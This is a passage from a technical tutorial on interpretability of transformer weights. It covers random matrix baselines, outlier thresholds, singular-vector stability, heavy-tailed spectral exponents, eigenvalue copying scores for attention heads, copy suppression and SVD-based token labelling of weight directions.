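The law becomes exact as both dimensions grow to infinity with their ratio fixed. The entries need not be Gaussian, but the largest singular value stays near $s_+$ only if very large entries are rare.

An MLP weight matrix in GPT-2 Small is 768 by 3,072. If a matrix of this size has random entries with standard deviation 0.02, its singular values should lie between $0.02 \times (55.43 - 27.71) \approx 0.55$ and $0.02 \times (55.43 + 27.71) \approx 1.66$, where 55.43 and 27.71 are the square roots of the dimensions. At this size the largest singular value usually falls within about 0.02 of the upper edge, so 1.67 is unremarkable, but 1.8 would be very unlikely by chance. For a 768 by 768 matrix with the same standard deviation, the range is 0 to 1.11, so a singular value near zero is consistent with chance, and 1.5 would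 be a clear outlier.

To apply the law, we need a value for $\sigma$. The standard deviation of the trained weights can be too high, because it includes any structure we hope to detect. Adding one component with a singular value of 10 to the example raises the estimate from 0.020 to 0.021 and moves the upper edge to 1.75, which would hide a second outlier at 1.70. Fitting $\sigma$ to the middle of the spectrum is safer. The standard deviation at initialisation can also mislead, because weight decay shrinks the weights during training and can move the whole bulk away from the predicted curve without any new structure.

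The law also fails for products of matrices. Suppose a head's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are random 64 by 768 matrices with entries of standard deviation 0.02. The entries of $W_Q^\top W_K$ have standard deviation 0.0032, so the law would put the upper edge for a 768 by 768 matrix at 0.18. But the 64 non-zero singular values of the product lie between about 0.19 and 0.44, so all of them would count as outliers even though the weights are random.

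### The threshold for an outlier

Now suppose we plant a signal in the noise by adding $\theta u v^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are fixed unit vectors. If $\theta$ is small, the signal does not show up in the spectrum at all. It produces an outlier only when

$$\theta > \sigma (mn)^{1/4},$$

which is 0.78 for the 768 by 3,072 example. Theorists call this change the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The threshold is less than half the upper edge of 1.66 because noise along the signal's directions adds to it. Above the threshold, the largest singular value is $\sqrt{(\theta^2 + \sigma^2 m)(\theta^2 + \sigma^2 n)}\,/\,\theta$, and its singular vectors begin to align with $u$ and $v$.

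| Planted strength $\theta$ | Largest singular value | Angle to $u$ (768 entries) | Angle to $v$ (3,072 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.66, the edge of the bulk | about 90° | about 90° |
| 1 | 1.71 | 46° | 58° |
| 3 | 3.25 | 11° | 21° |

A planted signal of strength 1 produces a detectable outlier, but the outlier's singular vectors are still poor estimates of the planted directions. A label based on the tokens or neurons with the largest weights in such a vector therefore partly describes noise.

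Passing the threshold is a weak test for very elongated matrices. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) considers matrices with a short window of training steps along one dimension and a network's parameters along the other. Even the weakest signal in these matrices is at least 20 times the threshold, and the gaps between the signals' singular values are what matter.

### How outliers emerge in training

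Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, worked out when an outlier appears in the spectrum of a simple linear model. A student matrix starts with random weights and learns to match a rank-one teacher matrix. With step size $\epsilon$, each step multiplies the student's weights by $1-\epsilon$ and adds $\epsilon$ times the teacher's. After $t$ steps, the student's weights are the initial noise multiplied by $(1-\epsilon)^t$ plus the teacher's signal multiplied by $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$.

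Suppose the matrix has four times as many columns as rows, the initial variance of each entry is one over the number of columns, and $\epsilon = 0.1$. After five steps the signal has strength 0.410, just under the threshold of 0.418. After six steps it has strength 0.469, the threshold has fallen to 0.376, and an outlier appears. The student had already covered more than 40% of the distance to the teacher before the outlier appeared, so a network can have learned something even when its spectrum has no outliers.

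Even an outlier far from the bulk can be a by-product of training instead of something the network was supposed to learn. Park and colleagues found that steps that are too large can produce isolated eigenvalues unrelated to the signal. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the part of a student's weights that lies outside the teacher's directions. The top eigenvalue of that part averaged 63.3 over five seeds, while the initial random weights give a bulk edge of 4.

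It is also unclear how well a fixed bulk with a few outliers describes the spectra of language models. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, found that this description fits image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. A few singular values left the bulk over thousands of steps while the bulk stayed where it was, and networks with 256 channels behaved much like those with 2,048. But when they trained GPT-style models on 4 billion tokens, the entire bulk changed shape. They suggest that this happened because language models have so many outputs. One of their models had a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so training could change the weights in every direction at once. In such a model, the number of singular values above the edge does not measure how much the model has learned, because the rest of the spectrum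 also reflects training.

A model can keep learning after its spectrum has stabilised. *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that the normalised spectra of GPT-2 and LLaMA models settle early in pretraining while the weights keep changing.

### Structure among the smallest singular values

*Small Singular Values Matter*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, found pronounced departures from random matrix theory among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, where most people look for structure. An earlier version, *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), describes the design in detail.

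Staats and colleagues compared the weight matrices of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's older, 768-dimensional BERT, with the Marchenko–Pastur law. In both models, the query matrices had many large outliers, while the attention output matrices stayed close to the curve expected for random matrices and rarely had singular values above 2.5. In BERT, the first matrix of the MLP had outliers on both sides of the bulk. Outliers can occur below the bulk because this matrix is not square, which puts the bulk's lower edge above zero.

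Staats and colleagues then checked whether the outliers were related to the data. They computed the covariance matrix of BERT's activations on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and found the eigenvector most closely aligned with each right singular vector. In the MLP matrix of the first block, the overlap (the cosine of the angle) exceeded 0.5 for singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower inside the bulk. The overlap at the ends is well above chance, since a random direction in 768 dimensions has a best overlap of only about 0.12 with any of 768 perpendicular directions. However, the researchers didn't subtract the mean activation before computing the covariance, so some of the overlap may come from the average activation and not from a direction along which activations vary.

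They also tested whether the entries of each singular vector follow a Gaussian distribution, as those of a random direction would. This test gives weaker evidence because its result depends on the coordinate axes. A random rotation of the space would make almost any learned direction pass as random.

Removing singular values gives more direct evidence. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ with five random seeds, reaching an average accuracy of 73.6%. They then divided each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size and set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth lowered accuracy the most for every type of matrix. For the first MLP matrix, removing the smallest tenth also lowered accuracy substantially. The smallest singular values of the key matrices deviated from randomness too, but removing them had no significant effect on BoolQ,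 though it did affect a different task, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The NeurIPS version adds that removing the singular values that deviate from the random prediction raises a language model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, far more than removing values from the bulk.

A small singular value can matter because it is only a gain, and the output also depends on how much the activations vary. If activations have a standard deviation of 20 along a direction with gain 0.3, the output has a standard deviation of 6, twice that from a direction with standard deviation 1 and gain 3. A small singular value may also keep a strong signal out of a particular layer. For example, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) shows that signals along the smallest singular directions of the embedding and unembedding matrices are responsible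 for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive attention not needed elsewhere.

Staats and colleagues found that removing larger portions of the bulk significantly degraded the network, even though the bulk looked random. They attribute this to later layers adapting to whatever an earlier matrix does, including the parts that training never changed. But in *Boundary Between Noise and Information Applied to Filtering Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024), the same three researchers filtered the noise out of networks trained on data with some wrong labels, and accuracy on new data improved significantly.

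Staats and colleagues also inferred that fine-tuning, and perhaps the training that makes models safe and helpful, is stored mainly in the small singular values, but this claim needs more caution. When they removed the smallest tenth of singular values from nearly all of BERT's matrices before fine-tuning, accuracy hardly changed. The same removal after fine-tuning caused a significant drop, and in the NeurIPS version of the paper the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups. However, fine-tuning gives the model a chance to repair earlier damage, so the order would matter wherever fine-tuning stored its changes. They also did not test a safety-trained model.

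### When a single vector is stable enough to interpret

A singular value can be well above the bulk while its singular vector is unreliable, because the stability of a vector depends on the distance to the neighbouring values. For a symmetric matrix, the Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far an error matrix $E$ can turn an eigenvector. A convenient form is

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\|E\|}{\text{gap}},$$

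where $\|E\|$ is the spectral norm of the error and the gap is the distance from the eigenvector's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue. Wedin's theorem gives similar limits for singular vectors.

The diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1.01 has eigenvectors along the axes. Adding an error of 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries turns the eigenvectors by an angle $\theta$. For a 2 by 2 matrix, this angle is given exactly by $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.01/\text{gap}$, where the gap is the difference between the diagonal entries. Here the gap is 0.01, so $\tan 2\theta = 2$ and the eigenvectors turn by about 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 1 and 2 instead, the same error turns them by only 0.57 degrees. The bound allows up to 1.15 degrees in the second case and doesn't limit the angle in the first.

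If a diagonal matrix has entries 1, 1.01 and 2, an error of norm 0.01 can thoroughly mix the first two eigenvectors. But the plane they span tilts by at most 1.2 degrees, because the relevant gap is the 0.99 between 1.01 and 2. A claim that a layer reads from this plane would still hold, but separate labels for the two vectors would not. A single vector should be interpreted only if the gaps on both sides of its eigenvalue are much larger than the likely error. Otherwise, it should be grouped with its neighbours until there is a clear gap around the group, and the subspace they span should be interpreted instead.

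By this rule, individual vectors from the bulk are almost never interpretable. In the 768 by 3,072 example, 768 singular values lie in an interval of length 1.11, so the average gap is 0.0014. Rounding every weight to three decimal places produces an error matrix with a spectral norm of about 0.024, 17 times the average gap. Random errors usually turn vectors less than the worst case allows, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the vectors stay close to their original directions.

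The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, even when the vector is perfectly stable. Replacing $u_i$ and $v_i$ with $-u_i$ and $-v_i$ leaves $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ unchanged, so the software's choice between them has no meaning. Calling one end of a singular vector the "positive" concept is therefore a mistake, as is averaging vectors from several runs without first matching their signs. The relative sign of $u_i$ and $v_i$ does matter, because flipping $u_i$ alone would negate that component's output.

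### Heavy-tailed exponents

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a more ambitious use of weight spectra in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They found that in many well-trained networks, the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ (the squared singular values of $W$) seemed to have a long tail with density proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, with no clean division between a bulk and a few outliers. They called this heavy-tailed self-regularisation because they believed that training itself builds up correlations at many scales and so limits overfitting.

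To fit the exponent, one chooses a cutoff $\lambda_{\min}$ and uses the $k$ eigenvalues above it:

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

The usual procedure is to try many cutoffs and keep the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions. According to Martin and Mahoney, well-trained layers tend to have exponents between about 2 and 6, with lower values in that range indicating better training. In 2021, they and Peng reported that averages based on $\alpha$, computed without any training or test data, track the test accuracy of published models within an architecture family. In *SETOL* (2025), Martin and Hinrichs derive the measure from statistical mechanics, with $\alpha = 2$ as the ideal. They also propose a second condition, that the product of the suitably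 scaled tail eigenvalues should be close to 1. The two measures agreed well in their tests on a small three-layer network and on large pretrained models.

The fitted exponent can depend heavily on how many eigenvalues are included, even for a random matrix. If we apply the formula to the top 50 eigenvalues of the random 768 by 3,072 example, $\hat\alpha$ is about 14, which correctly suggests an untrained layer. With the top 384 it is about 3.5, well inside the range for good training, although the matrix is untrained and its eigenvalues don't follow a power law. A goodness-of-fit test would reject the second fit, which would put 11% of the tail above the matrix's largest eigenvalue, but we can't see this problem from the exponent alone. Even when a power law is correct, the standard error is about $(\alpha-1)/\sqrt{k}$. For $\alpha = 3$ and 50 eigenvalues this is 0.28, as large as many of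 the differences between layers that people interpret. Power-law fits to activation spectra have the same weaknesses.

In independent work, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) also questioned whether the spectra follow a power law. They examined the large singular values of trained image networks with a different estimator and concluded that no single tail exponent describes them in general. Heavy tails can also have other causes. In the model that Park and colleagues studied, a power-law spectrum eventually develops when the step size is too large for stable training. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) connects the power-law decay in embedding matrices to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few words make up much of any text. The exponent for an embedding matrix may therefore reflect the data more than the quality of training.

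Martin and Mahoney found that, in models from a contest on predicting generalisation, their shape-based measures worked well among networks of the same depth but could do poorly when the comparison included different depths. So there is reasonable evidence for using $\alpha$ to compare similar models, but much less for judging a single layer by whether its exponent falls between 2 and 6.

### A short protocol

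1. Choose the statistic before looking at the spectrum, for example the largest singular value or the share of the squared norm in the first ten components.

2. Compute the same statistic for at least 100 random matrices with the same shape and standard deviation, and for 100 copies of the real matrix with its entries shuffled. An outlier that survives shuffling comes from a few very large weights, not from their arrangement. For a product, randomise each factor and then multiply. With activations, the baseline should keep any smoothness over time, because even random walks have wave-shaped principal components.

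3. Allow for the number of matrices tested. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a test with a 1% false positive rate would flag one or two of them even if all were random.

4. If the matrix comes from data, as a covariance matrix or a Hessian does, compute it separately on two halves of the data. Compare single vectors by the absolute value of their cosine, and $k$-dimensional subspaces by the average squared cosine of the angles between them. Two random subspaces score $k/d$ on average in $d$ dimensions, which for $k=10$ and $d=768$ is about 0.013.

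5. Train several models with different seeds. Park and colleagues could compare top eigenvectors between seeds because the teacher fixed the axes. Hidden layers of separately trained networks have no common axes, so compare their singular values, or align the networks on the same inputs first.

6. If the claim is that a component matters, remove it and measure the effect, then do the same with randomly chosen components of similar total squared norm. *Shortcuts in the Tail*, an ICML 2026 paper, includes random controls of this kind. In its main experiments, removing the smallest components of a fine-tuning update made three language models rely less on misleading cues, at a cost of less than two percentage points of accuracy.

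## Detecting copying in attention heads from eigenvalues

A copying head is an attention head that raises the probability of whatever token it attends to. This helps a language model because a name that has appeared once in a text is likely to appear again. Elhage and colleagues wanted to find these heads without searching through billions of matrix entries. Since a copying head should map a token back to itself, much as a matrix maps an eigenvector to a multiple of itself, they tried summarising each head by the eigenvalues of its OV circuit.

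### Computing the score

The method starts from the head's map from tokens to logits,

$$M = W_U W_O W_V W_E .$$

Column $j$ of $M$ is what the head adds to every token's logit when it attends only to token $j$, and the diagonal entry $M_{jj}$ is the effect on token $j$ itself. An eigenvector of $M$ gives each token a weight. If its eigenvalue is positive, a mixture of source tokens with those weights adds a positive multiple of the same weights to the logits. Most eigenvectors have weights of both signs, so they divide tokens into two opposing sets, such as singular and plural words. When the eigenvalue is positive, each set raises its own logits and lowers those of the other.

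Take a vocabulary of four tokens, "he", "him", "she" and "her", in that order, and a head of width 2 with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.75 & -0.75 & -0.25 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 & -0.25 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & -0.25 & 0.25 & 0.75 \\ -0.25 & -0.75 & 0.75 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which separates masculine from feminine, has eigenvalue 2. The vector $(1,-1,1,-1)$, which separates subject forms from object forms, has eigenvalue $-1$. The other two eigenvalues are zero. This head copies gender and reverses grammatical case, so attending to "he" raises "him" by 0.75 and "he" by only 0.25.

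For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ would take about 10 gigabytes to store, and finding its eigenvalues directly would be very slow. But $M$ is a product $AB$, where $A = W_U W_O$ is 50,000 by 64 and $B = W_V W_E$ is 64 by 50,000. By the swap rule for products, $M$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the 64 by 64 matrix $BA$. The rule holds because multiplying $ABv = \lambda v$ by $B$ gives $(BA)(Bv) = \lambda (Bv)$, and $Bv$ can't be zero unless $\lambda$ is. If $w$ is the eigenvector of $BA$ for a given eigenvalue, $Aw$ shows which tokens that eigenvalue involves. Writing $BA$ as $W_V (W_E W_U) W_O$ saves more computation, since the product in brackets is the same for every head and only has to be computed once.

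The copying score is then

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

The score is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive and $-1$ if they are all negative. The imaginary parts of complex eigenvalues cancel in the numerator, so rotation moves the score towards zero. The pronoun head's score is $(2-1)/(2+1) = 1/3$.

This number weights eigenvalues by size, so it is not the fraction that are positive, though people sometimes describe it that way, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* does. A head with eigenvalues 5, $-1$, $-1$ and $-1$ has a positive score, 0.25, even though three of the four are negative.

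Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the eigenvalues. For example, a head that raises all logits by 1, whichever token it attends to, has a score of 1 but no effect on the prediction. Subtracting the average row of $W_U$ from every row fixes this.

The other adjustment is to the embedding. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied had no MLPs, but in GPT-2 the first MLP helps embed tokens. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, therefore replaced $W_E$ with the output of the first MLP for each token. That output is also a table with one vector per token, so the 64 by 64 shortcut still works. Heads in the first layer come before this MLP, so the original $W_E$ applies to them.

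### The score of a random head

Elhage and colleagues used the Ginibre ensemble as their baseline, which consists of random square matrices with independent Gaussian entries. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are spread evenly over a disc around zero, apart from an excess exactly on the real line and a shortage just beside it. Positive and negative values are equally likely. The OV circuit is a product of several matrices, so the comparison isn't exact, but they found the eigenvalues of their randomly initialised heads looked much the same.

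The baseline also shows how much the score varies by chance. For a 64 by 64 Ginibre matrix with entries of standard deviation 1, the eigenvalues add up to the trace, which has a standard deviation of 8. Their magnitudes average about 5.3 and add up to about 341. Dividing 8 by 341 gives a standard deviation of about 0.02 for the score of a random head, so even a score of 0.2 would be far outside the range expected by chance.

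Trained embeddings can make chance results much more extreme. If all the token embeddings share a large common component, one eigenvalue of $BA$ may be much larger in magnitude than the rest, even when $W_O$ and $W_V$ are random. The score will then be near 1 or $-1$, depending on that eigenvalue's arbitrary sign. A safer baseline randomises $W_O$ and $W_V$ but keeps the model's own $W_E$ and $W_U$.

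### Copying heads and induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer attention-only model were significantly copying by this measure. They reached the same conclusion by reading the largest entries of the matrices. Some of the copying was indirect. Their tokenizer represented " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without a space into "R" and "alph". Some heads, on reaching "R", attended back to " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

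They then used the score to test an explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model. To repeat what followed an earlier copy of the current token, such a head has to find the right place and then copy from it. The copying should give the OV circuit positive eigenvalues. The search depends on a first-layer head that writes each token's identity into the position after it, where the induction head's keys can read it. If $W'_O W'_V$ is the OV circuit of that earlier head, the relevant part of the attention score is

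$$W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W'_O W'_V W_E .$$

This matrix compares the current token with the token just before the source. Positive eigenvalues mean that, on average, the attention score is higher when the two tokens match. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by its OV and QK scores, and all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are high.

They had picked out these heads for their unusually strong connection to the earlier head, which is the same connection the QK score describes. They argued that this doesn't make the result circular, because a strong connection need not be a positive one. They measured strength by a Frobenius norm, which is the same for a matrix and its negative, so selecting heads by it gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues or a positive OV score. The bug in their library doesn't undermine this argument, because the quantity they computed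 by mistake was also a norm. The result comes from one small model with a handful of induction heads, so it supports their account of that model better than it supports the score as a general detector.

Anyone who extends the method to QK circuits should avoid simply counting signs. If the same vector $x$ serves as query and key, the score before scaling is

$$(W_Q x)\cdot(W_K x) = \tfrac14 \|W_Q x + W_K x\|^2 - \tfrac14 \|W_Q x - W_K x\|^2 .$$

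For a head of width 64, each squared length is a sum of 64 squares. The symmetric part of the QK matrix therefore has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, barring exact coincidences in the weights, whether or not the head has learned anything. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) reports these equal counts in fourteen language models and attributes them to how the head is constructed. Training changes the sizes of the eigenvalues, and the copying score, unlike a count, takes those sizes into account.

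### Copying on average

The numerator of the score is the trace of $M$, so the score is positive exactly when the average diagonal entry is positive. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe a positive score as evidence of "copying on average". Individual tokens can still lower their own logits, as one did under the earlier matrix $B$ with eigenvalues 1 and 2. The average also gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so a head that copies thousands of rare fragments would score well even if it suppressed "the", which appears in text far more often than any of them.

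Elhage and colleagues considered two alternatives. One is to look at the diagonal of $M$, which shows which tokens raise their own logits and by how much. The other is to count how often a token's own logit is the one it raises most, or is among the $k$ it raises most. Setting $k$ above 1 allows for tokens that differ only in capitalisation or a leading space.

These measures can disagree. In the pronoun example, every diagonal entry is positive, but no token raises itself the most, so the head gets the maximum score on one test and zero on the other. The scores differ because the head copies gender without copying words. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in slightly larger models, where some heads copied a mixture of gender, number and tense that helps with pronouns and verb endings. They didn't think any of the measures was a fully robust definition of copying, but they kept the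 eigenvalue score because it agreed with the others and with manual inspection.

Later researchers have mostly measured copying by counting tokens. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes a "copy score" that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. To compute it, researchers pass a token's representation after the first MLP through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, then check whether the token has one of the five highest logits. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses the same score to check whether name-copying heads keep copying names throughout training. These tests take more computation to run over a whole vocabulary, but researchers can choose the tokens that matter, and a result such as "copies 80% of names" is easier to interpret than a ratio of eigenvalues.

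### Negative eigenvalues

A head can have a negative score for several reasons. Elhage and colleagues noticed that some heads with large negative eigenvalues attend mainly to the current token, and suggested that these heads delete information from the residual stream to make room for other information.

The best-studied case is copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues examined head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head detects that prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the diagonal entry of the head's token-to-logit map was among the ten most negative in its column. In 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token in real text, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

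McDougall and colleagues also tested how much of the head's behaviour this explains. They kept only its negative effect on the token it attended to, and only when the model was already predicting that token strongly. They replaced everything else with average values. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's old and new probabilities, and compared it with the divergence from averaging out the head's whole direct contribution to the logits. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of what the head does. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker cases in the Pythia models.

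Suppression also complicates ablation tests of copying heads. When GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right name, removing the three main name-copying heads leaves the suppression heads with less to suppress. This reduced suppression accounts for 39% of the compensation by later heads. A researcher who ablates a copying head and sees a small drop in performance may therefore underestimate what the head normally contributes.

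Antonym heads, which map "hot" to "cold" and "true" to "false", have negative eigenvalues for a different reason. A head that exactly swaps two tokens has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 1 along $(1,1)$, the topic the two words share, and $-1$ along $(1,-1)$, the contrast between them. Its copying score is zero. If the head also lowers the logit of the word it attends to, by 0.5 say, the eigenvalues become 0.5 and $-1.5$ and the score falls to $-0.5$.

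One researcher used 54 pairs of opposites to look for antonym heads in 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters, and found them in 11. The best head in Pythia-1b ranked the listed opposite above all the other listed words a little over 60% of the time, and some of its errors, such as "soft" for "loud", were reasonable answers. In almost all the models, the largest eigenvalues of the top-scoring head were negative and nearly real. A random sample of other heads didn't show this pattern, and neither did a head that predicted any word from the same category. One antonym head in Pythia-2.8b also suppressed the word it attended to.

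The same researcher then replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, in four models reading lists of opposites. In two of the four, the head with the highest antonym score caused the largest rise in loss. This is reasonable evidence that antonym heads matter for the task, but not that the negative eigenvalues are responsible. An attempt to manipulate the inverted directions was inconclusive, perhaps because these heads also translate from embedding space to unembedding space.

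So a score well below zero might indicate deletion, copy suppression or the production of opposites. Telling these apart requires the attention pattern and the largest off-diagonal entries of $M$.

### Later uses in small models

In very small models, the score has usually matched other evidence about what a head does. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trains a one-layer model with two heads to read sequences containing two names, one of them repeated, and output the unrepeated name. One head's OV circuit has the positive eigenvalues of a copying head, and its output points along the sum of the two names. The other head has both positive eigenvalues and complex ones with negative real parts, and its output points mostly along the difference between the correct name and the wrong one. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the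 wrong name. A model with a single head also learned to copy names, but attended about equally to both and could only guess between them.

In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) applied the score to a three-layer model that continues sequences in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant. The heads in the final layer had negative scores. They attended to vectors similar to the current one and subtracted them, apparently to correct an overestimate from the first layer. To test whether the heads attend by similarity, Bhargav and Gu replaced the QK circuits of five of them with random low-rank approximations to the identity, and the model's error stayed at 0.0001.

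In a 2026 experiment on a 24-head character-level transformer trained on texts by Nietzsche, one head had a copying score of 0.615, and the next highest was 0.35. The quotation mark had the highest value on the diagonal of that head's token-to-logit map, which suggested that the head might have learned to close quotations. But on a few handwritten prompts, it generally attended to whatever character had followed the previous occurrence of the current one, as an induction head does. The OV circuit also raised the logit of ")" when the head attended to "(", but the head attended to the most recent bracket whether or not it was already closed. The score correctly identified a copying head, but it can't show when the head copies because it is computed from the OV circuit alone.

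### Evidence from larger models

Very few studies seem to have tested the eigenvalue score on large models, and none seem to show how well it works on current ones. The closest test is in *ReDeEP*, in which Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied why Llama-2-7B's answers sometimes contradict documents it has been given. They wanted to rank the model's 1,024 heads by copying but thought the eigenvalues would take too much computation, so they combined the absolute value of the trace with rough bounds on where the eigenvalues could lie. When they replaced the attention scores of the top 32 heads with noise, the model's loss on truthful answers rose considerably more than when they did the same to nearby heads.

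This is some evidence that the ranking found important heads, but it doesn't test the copying score. Taking the absolute value of the trace discards its sign, so a strong copy-suppression head could rank as a strong copier. This matters because Sun and colleagues suggest that suppression heads may cause some of the errors they were studying. The approximation was also unnecessary. Heads in Llama-2-7B have a width of 128, so swapping the factors reduces the problem to a 128 by 128 matrix for each head, which a laptop can solve in a fraction of a second.

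For larger models, there is better evidence about the token-counting approach. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) tested the heads of six models on 20 relations, including copying, country to capital, and word to antonym. A head counted as implementing a relation if the right answer was among its top-scoring tokens for at least 15% of the pairs. For copying, the right answer had to be the top token, or one of the top three in the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary contains more variants of each word. Random matrices with matching statistics almost never passed, with five false positives in GPT-2 XL and none in the other models.

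| Model | Heads | Copying | Name copying | Copy suppression | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 35 | 71 | 8 | 12 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 11 | 27 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 1 | 14 | 2 | 11 |

Only one of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1 70B passed the general copying test, while 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model counted as copying heads by their eigenvalue score. The two criteria are too different to compare these results directly. Heads in a large model may specialise in copying certain kinds of token, as the larger number of name-copying heads suggests. A head that copies only broad properties such as gender would also fail a test that requires the exact word. Computing the eigenvalue score for the Llama heads would help to separate these explanations.

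The token counts predict how heads behave. Across heads in Llama-3.1 8B, the name-copying score computed from the weights had a correlation of 0.95 with how often a head promoted the right name on prompts, compared with about 0.75 for general copying. Removing the name-copying heads from Pythia 12B reduced its accuracy on a name-copying task from 100% to 24%, while removing the same number of random heads had no effect. Elhelo and Geva found fewer recognisable heads in early layers, where the residual stream may not yet represent anything that the unembedding can translate into tokens. The eigenvalue score uses the same unembedding, so a low score in an early layer is weak evidence that the head doesn't copy.

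## Reading weight matrices through their singular vectors

The copying score tests for one behaviour chosen in advance. The SVD of a weight matrix suits more open questions, because it lists the directions the matrix reads from and writes to without any assumption about what they mean. Researchers label these directions with words to find out what a component deals with, and compare directions across components to find out which components pass information to each other.

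### Labelling directions with tokens

The method folds in the normalisation, computes the SVD, and keeps the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. These are the input directions for the first matrix of an MLP, the output directions for the second, and both for an OV circuit. Multiplying one of these vectors by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token, and the tokens with the highest and lowest scores serve as the vector's label.

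Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the unembedding vectors of "fire", "flame", "the" and "ice" are $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-2,-0.5)$. A head with output direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ gives them scores of 2.2, 1.4, 0.1 and $-1.9$. If the gain is 3 and the head's input has a component of 1 along the matching input direction, the head raises the logit of "fire" by 6.6 and lowers that of "ice" by 5.7, ignoring later layers and the final normalisation. A component of $-1$ reverses these changes, so a label for the direction should cover both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring tokens.

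For an output direction, the scores describe its effect on the logits, at least when few layers remain. They are less reliable for an input direction, because the model never multiplies that direction by the unembedding. In that case, the scores are informative only if the residual stream represents input tokens and predicted tokens in roughly the same way.

Millidge and Black introduced this use of the SVD in 2022, after finding that the same projection gave muddled lists for most individual neurons. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks. One head in block 22 had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another had a direction with fire-related words at one end and ice-related words at the other. They estimated that 70 to 80% of the top 50 directions in the later blocks were interpretable, but most directions in the earliest blocks were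 not. The QK circuits gave much poorer results than the OV circuits and MLPs.

The direction with the largest singular value was usually an exception, with the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. This direction probably reflects word frequency more than any topic, so a researcher who inspects only the top direction may wrongly conclude that a component has no clear topic.

As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to random Gaussian matrices and found no themes. This rules out the possibility that any matrix would produce themed lists, but it doesn't show that the singular vectors are better than other directions in the space a trained head writes to. A random mixture of the "newspapers" and "social media" directions might also look coherent. Testing this would require labelling random rotations of the head's own output directions.

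The labels are also uncertain. Millidge and Black spent about six hours judging 960 directions by hand and found that interpretability fell as the singular values got smaller. They then had GPT-3 propose a theme for each of the first 30 directions in every MLP of three GPT-2 models, and used a second prompt to check its answers. By this measure, 70 to 80% of directions were interpretable at every rank, with no decline. They called the disagreement "a major inconsistency". GPT-3 tended to produce themes for unrelated words, and the second prompt only partly corrected this, so the automatic figure is more likely to be too high.

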